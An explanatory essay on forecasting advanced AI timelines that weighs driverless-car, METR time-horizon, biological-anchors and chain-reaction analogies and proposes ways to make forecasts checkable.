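Forecasters of advanced AI often compare it to another technology. Those who expect a long wait usually cite driverless cars, while those who expect a short one cite smooth curves of progress or the nuclear chain reaction. Others treat AI much like a codebreaking quantum computer, by estimating how much computing it needs and predicting when that much will exist. These comparisons conflict less than they seem to, because most of them are about different questions. How quickly AI progresses, what level it has to reach and how quickly people will adopt it could each resemble a different technology.

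### Driverless cars

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving software team, compared AI agents with driverless cars in October 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He describes progress as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time makes a good demonstration, but reaching 99% takes as much work again, and so does reaching 99.9%. He expects agents to need about ten years of this work, and his standard for them is high. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that an agent should be almost like an employee or an intern you would hire.

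Extra nines of reliability matter most in long jobs. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step job without a mistake. At 99.9% per step the chance is 90%, and at 99.99% it is 99%.

That calculation assumes nobody catches the mistakes. Suppose an AI solves a problem on one attempt in ten, and a program can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. If the attempts are independent, 44 of them give a 99% chance of at least one right answer. A mathematician with a proof checker can therefore use an AI that is usually wrong, but a self-driving car gets only one attempt at each junction. Software also spreads faster than taxis, because a company can give every customer an improved model on the same day, while Waymo has to open its service one city at a time.

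Less than a year after the interview, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's later figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), are less impressive. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of the time at complex code for running models. With results like these, most employers would still want the work supervised. Karpathy's ten years already looks too long for a useful assistant, but it may not be for an employee whose work nobody has to check.

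In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, adoption by individual users and firms, and diffusion through society, which may require new laws and new ways of organising companies. Diffusion is slow where mistakes are dangerous. According to the magazine Prospect, they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, even if the models keep improving quickly. Their evidence includes hospital systems that were meant to predict conditions such as sepsis but often failed in real use.

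One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts much of this, including the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably, but objects to using these points to play down AI's likely impact. Adoption has been fast where customers needed no one's permission. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was already bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. The driverless-car comparison fits hospitals much better than programming. AI companies mostly do programming and computer experiments, so they could adopt AI long before hospitals do.

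### A smooth curve

The best-known curve comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, and the AI is often several times faster.

METR times professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs each AI model on every task six times. It then fits a curve of roughly the form

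chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

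A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts therefore help less than the calculation with 44 independent attempts suggests.

The horizon used to double about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on an earlier set of tasks (95% range 129 to 211), so the choice of tasks alone changed the estimate by a fifth. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a horizon of about one working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had argued early in 2026 that the fast trend would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but it hasn't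 slowed so far.

Individual horizon measurements are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In a reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that a plausible error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that is only about four months of progress.

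If b is 1 in this curve, raising an AI's success rate from 99% to 99.9% on tasks of a fixed length requires a horizon ten times as long, which would take about a year at the current pace. The next nine would take another year. Karpathy's constant effort per nine is therefore compatible with METR's exponential trend, and the disagreement is over how long each nine takes.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the curve is misleading about real work. An extrapolation based on METR's data gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. Naam puts the horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks at about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. If real work followed the same trend from this lower level, it would be only about two years behind. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October.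 If that continues, the gap will widen.

The factor of 133 is probably too large a correction. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI ability, and some real tasks may be impossible as stated. If a quarter of them are impossible, no AI can reach 80% success on tasks of any length. The gap is smaller at 50% success, because OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and METR's horizon is about a week.

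METR's newer tests support part of Naam's criticism. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't easily check either kind of work, so companies can't easily train models on it.

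### An uncertain requirement

Even a perfect trend can't give a date until someone specifies the horizon required. The AI Futures Project used METR's curve to forecast when a leading company would value AI above its human programmers. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says it is unclear which horizon this requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

A changed judgement about what a milestone requires can move its forecast date as much as new data can. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved the date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because progress had been faster than expected and partly because Kokotajlo had cut the required horizon at 80% success from three years to one. That threefold cut saves 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months at the doubling times Kokotajlo was using. On this rough calculation, the changed judgement about the requirement accounts for between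 a third and a half of the move.

In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate the requirement differently, by asking how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra averaged several guesses. Some started from the computing capacity of a human brain, and one counted all the calculations in all animal brains throughout evolution. Cotra then estimated how quickly companies would increase their spending, computing would get cheaper and training methods would become more efficient, and found the year when the available computation would match the requirement.

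The central date was in the early 2050s. By 2022 Cotra had moved it to 2040, a slip rate of about −6. Cotra's largest error was expecting the efficiency of training methods to improve by only about 30% a year. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that it had tripled each year. Together with growth in computing power, that made the *effective compute* for training AI grow 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in Cotra's forecast and a later version of the model.

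Astral Codex Ten describes the gap in 2020 as twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the efficiency figure cuts the 22 years to 13, so that figure accounts for most of the difference. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into the later version of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

A better training method lowers the computation that AI needs, just as a better algorithm lowers the number of qubits needed to break a key. In their quantum computing forecast, Sevilla and Riedel fitted trends to the hardware but took the number of qubits needed from other papers. Similarly, Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on the training efficiency part of her AI forecast, which she based mainly on one paper about image recognition.

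Everyone agrees, however, on what it means to factor a 2048-bit number, and researchers can calculate the resources a given method needs to do it. No one can do the same calculation for transformative AI, and the brain gives only a rough guide. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends brain-based estimates as a way to set limits on the date. But the 2020 biological anchors report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely, so its limits were too narrow as well.

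For example, suppose that in December 2026 an AI's 50% horizon is one working week, and that AI becomes transformative once the horizon reaches a certain length. The table gives the date when AI would become transformative for several lengths and doubling times.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Doubling every 3 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 2 | June 2027 | October 2027 | February 2028 |
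| 64 weeks | 6 | June 2028 | June 2029 | June 2030 |
| 4,096 weeks (about 80 working years) | 12 | December 2029 | December 2031 | December 2033 |
| No length is enough | – | No date | No date | No date |

A forecaster who knows that the requirement is 64 weeks and that the doubling time is between three and five months can give a one-year range, from June 2028 to June 2029. If the requirement could be anything from 4 to 4,096 weeks, the same trend gives a range of four and a half years, from June 2027 to December 2031. If there is also a 20% chance that no horizon is enough, no finite range can cover 90% of the possibilities. Better measurements of the trend would help a forecaster choose the doubling time (the column) but not the requirement (the row).

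A sound forecast can also drift because the requirement is unknown. Suppose AI is equally likely to need any whole number of doublings from 2 to 12 to become transformative, so the median estimate is 7. If four doublings pass without a transformation, the median rises to 8.5. From the second doubling onwards, the expected date would slip by about half a month every month, even though AI was improving exactly on trend.

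### A chain reaction in AI research

In the Chicago reactor, each split nucleus caused at least one more split. AI research might sustain itself in a similar way, with better AI doing more research and the research producing better AI. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

If each doubling of AI's ability takes D times as much research as the one before, and each doubling makes research go S times as fast, then each doubling takes D/S times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

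| D | S | D/S | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 9 days | 3 years |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 13 years | 50 years |

The threshold is D/S = 1. Below it, progress accelerates until it meets some other limit, while above it progress slows down even though AI helps at every step.

One likely limit is the computing power needed for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which research labour and experimental computing are equally important, so progress depends on the square root of each. If AI makes researchers nine times as fast while computing power stays the same, research goes only three times as fast.

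The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the company's main index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

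*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. It also notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up in ability and no lasting acceleration.

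Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this report, calculated how much AI must be speeding up researchers if the estimate is right. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Under the square-root model, researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. The easiest ideas also run out sooner at the new pace, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve. The agreement between the two figures is encouraging, but Cotra's depends heavily on the assumed model, and people are often poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

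A doubled pace doesn't show which side of the threshold AI research is on, because all three cases in the table could begin with a large gain in speed. To estimate D/S, researchers need to know whether the pace keeps rising with each new generation of AI. If Anthropic's progress is still about twice the old rate in late 2027, D/S is probably close to 1, counting the help from growing computing power. If it is four times the old rate, a chain reaction will look much more likely.

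Many forecasters did not wait for that. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if no one deliberately slowed progress. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The move to an earlier date followed a measurement by an outside team, which counts in its favour, but nobody else can yet reproduce that measurement.

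People may also remain the bottleneck. OpenAI warns of "many potential bottlenecks" and reports that its staff still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In METR's tests, models were weakest at this kind of work. The forecaster Ege Erdil puts the chance of an explosion in AI ability before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Although their estimates differ widely, both take seriously the possibility of a chain reaction within about two years.

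### Making a forecast that others can check

Because the comparisons apply to different stages, a forecaster should give separate probabilities for what AI will be able to do, whether that will be enough, and whether people will use it. The table shows two hypothetical forecasts for the end of 2030.

| Question | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach a 64-week horizon? | 80% | 80% |
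| If so, is that enough to transform the economy? | 90% | 50% |
| If both, will people have adopted it widely by then? | 70% | 20% |
| All three | 50% | 8% |

If they published only the last row, they would seem to disagree about how fast AI is improving, even though they agree exactly on that. The same can happen in real disagreements. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect human-level AI soon but think it will take much longer to change the physical world.

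Each question needs an exact definition. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that when a milestone may be only a few years away, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median wait. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace.

Forecasters should also publish ranges for their models' inputs. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, criticised the biological anchors model for using single values for inputs such as the growth in training efficiency. A wide range for that input would have shown how strongly the date depended on it, and would have given more weight to early dates. Ranges also make small errors visible quickly. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By November it was about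 a working week, close to the top of that range.

Finally, a forecaster should name in advance the observations that would move the date. The Redwood Research writer who pushed back their forecast in 2025 had a specific sign of very fast progress to check for, an eight-hour horizon by August. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%.

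A forecaster writing in December 2026 could make similar commitments. If the doubling time lengthens from five months to seven, the date for a 64-week horizon moves from June 2029 to June 2030. If AI reaches that horizon and companies still can't do without their researchers, the forecaster should rule out the shorter requirements and move the date later again. The first AI-designed test that METR's staff find useful would be a reason to move the date earlier, and the forecaster should write down in advance by how much.
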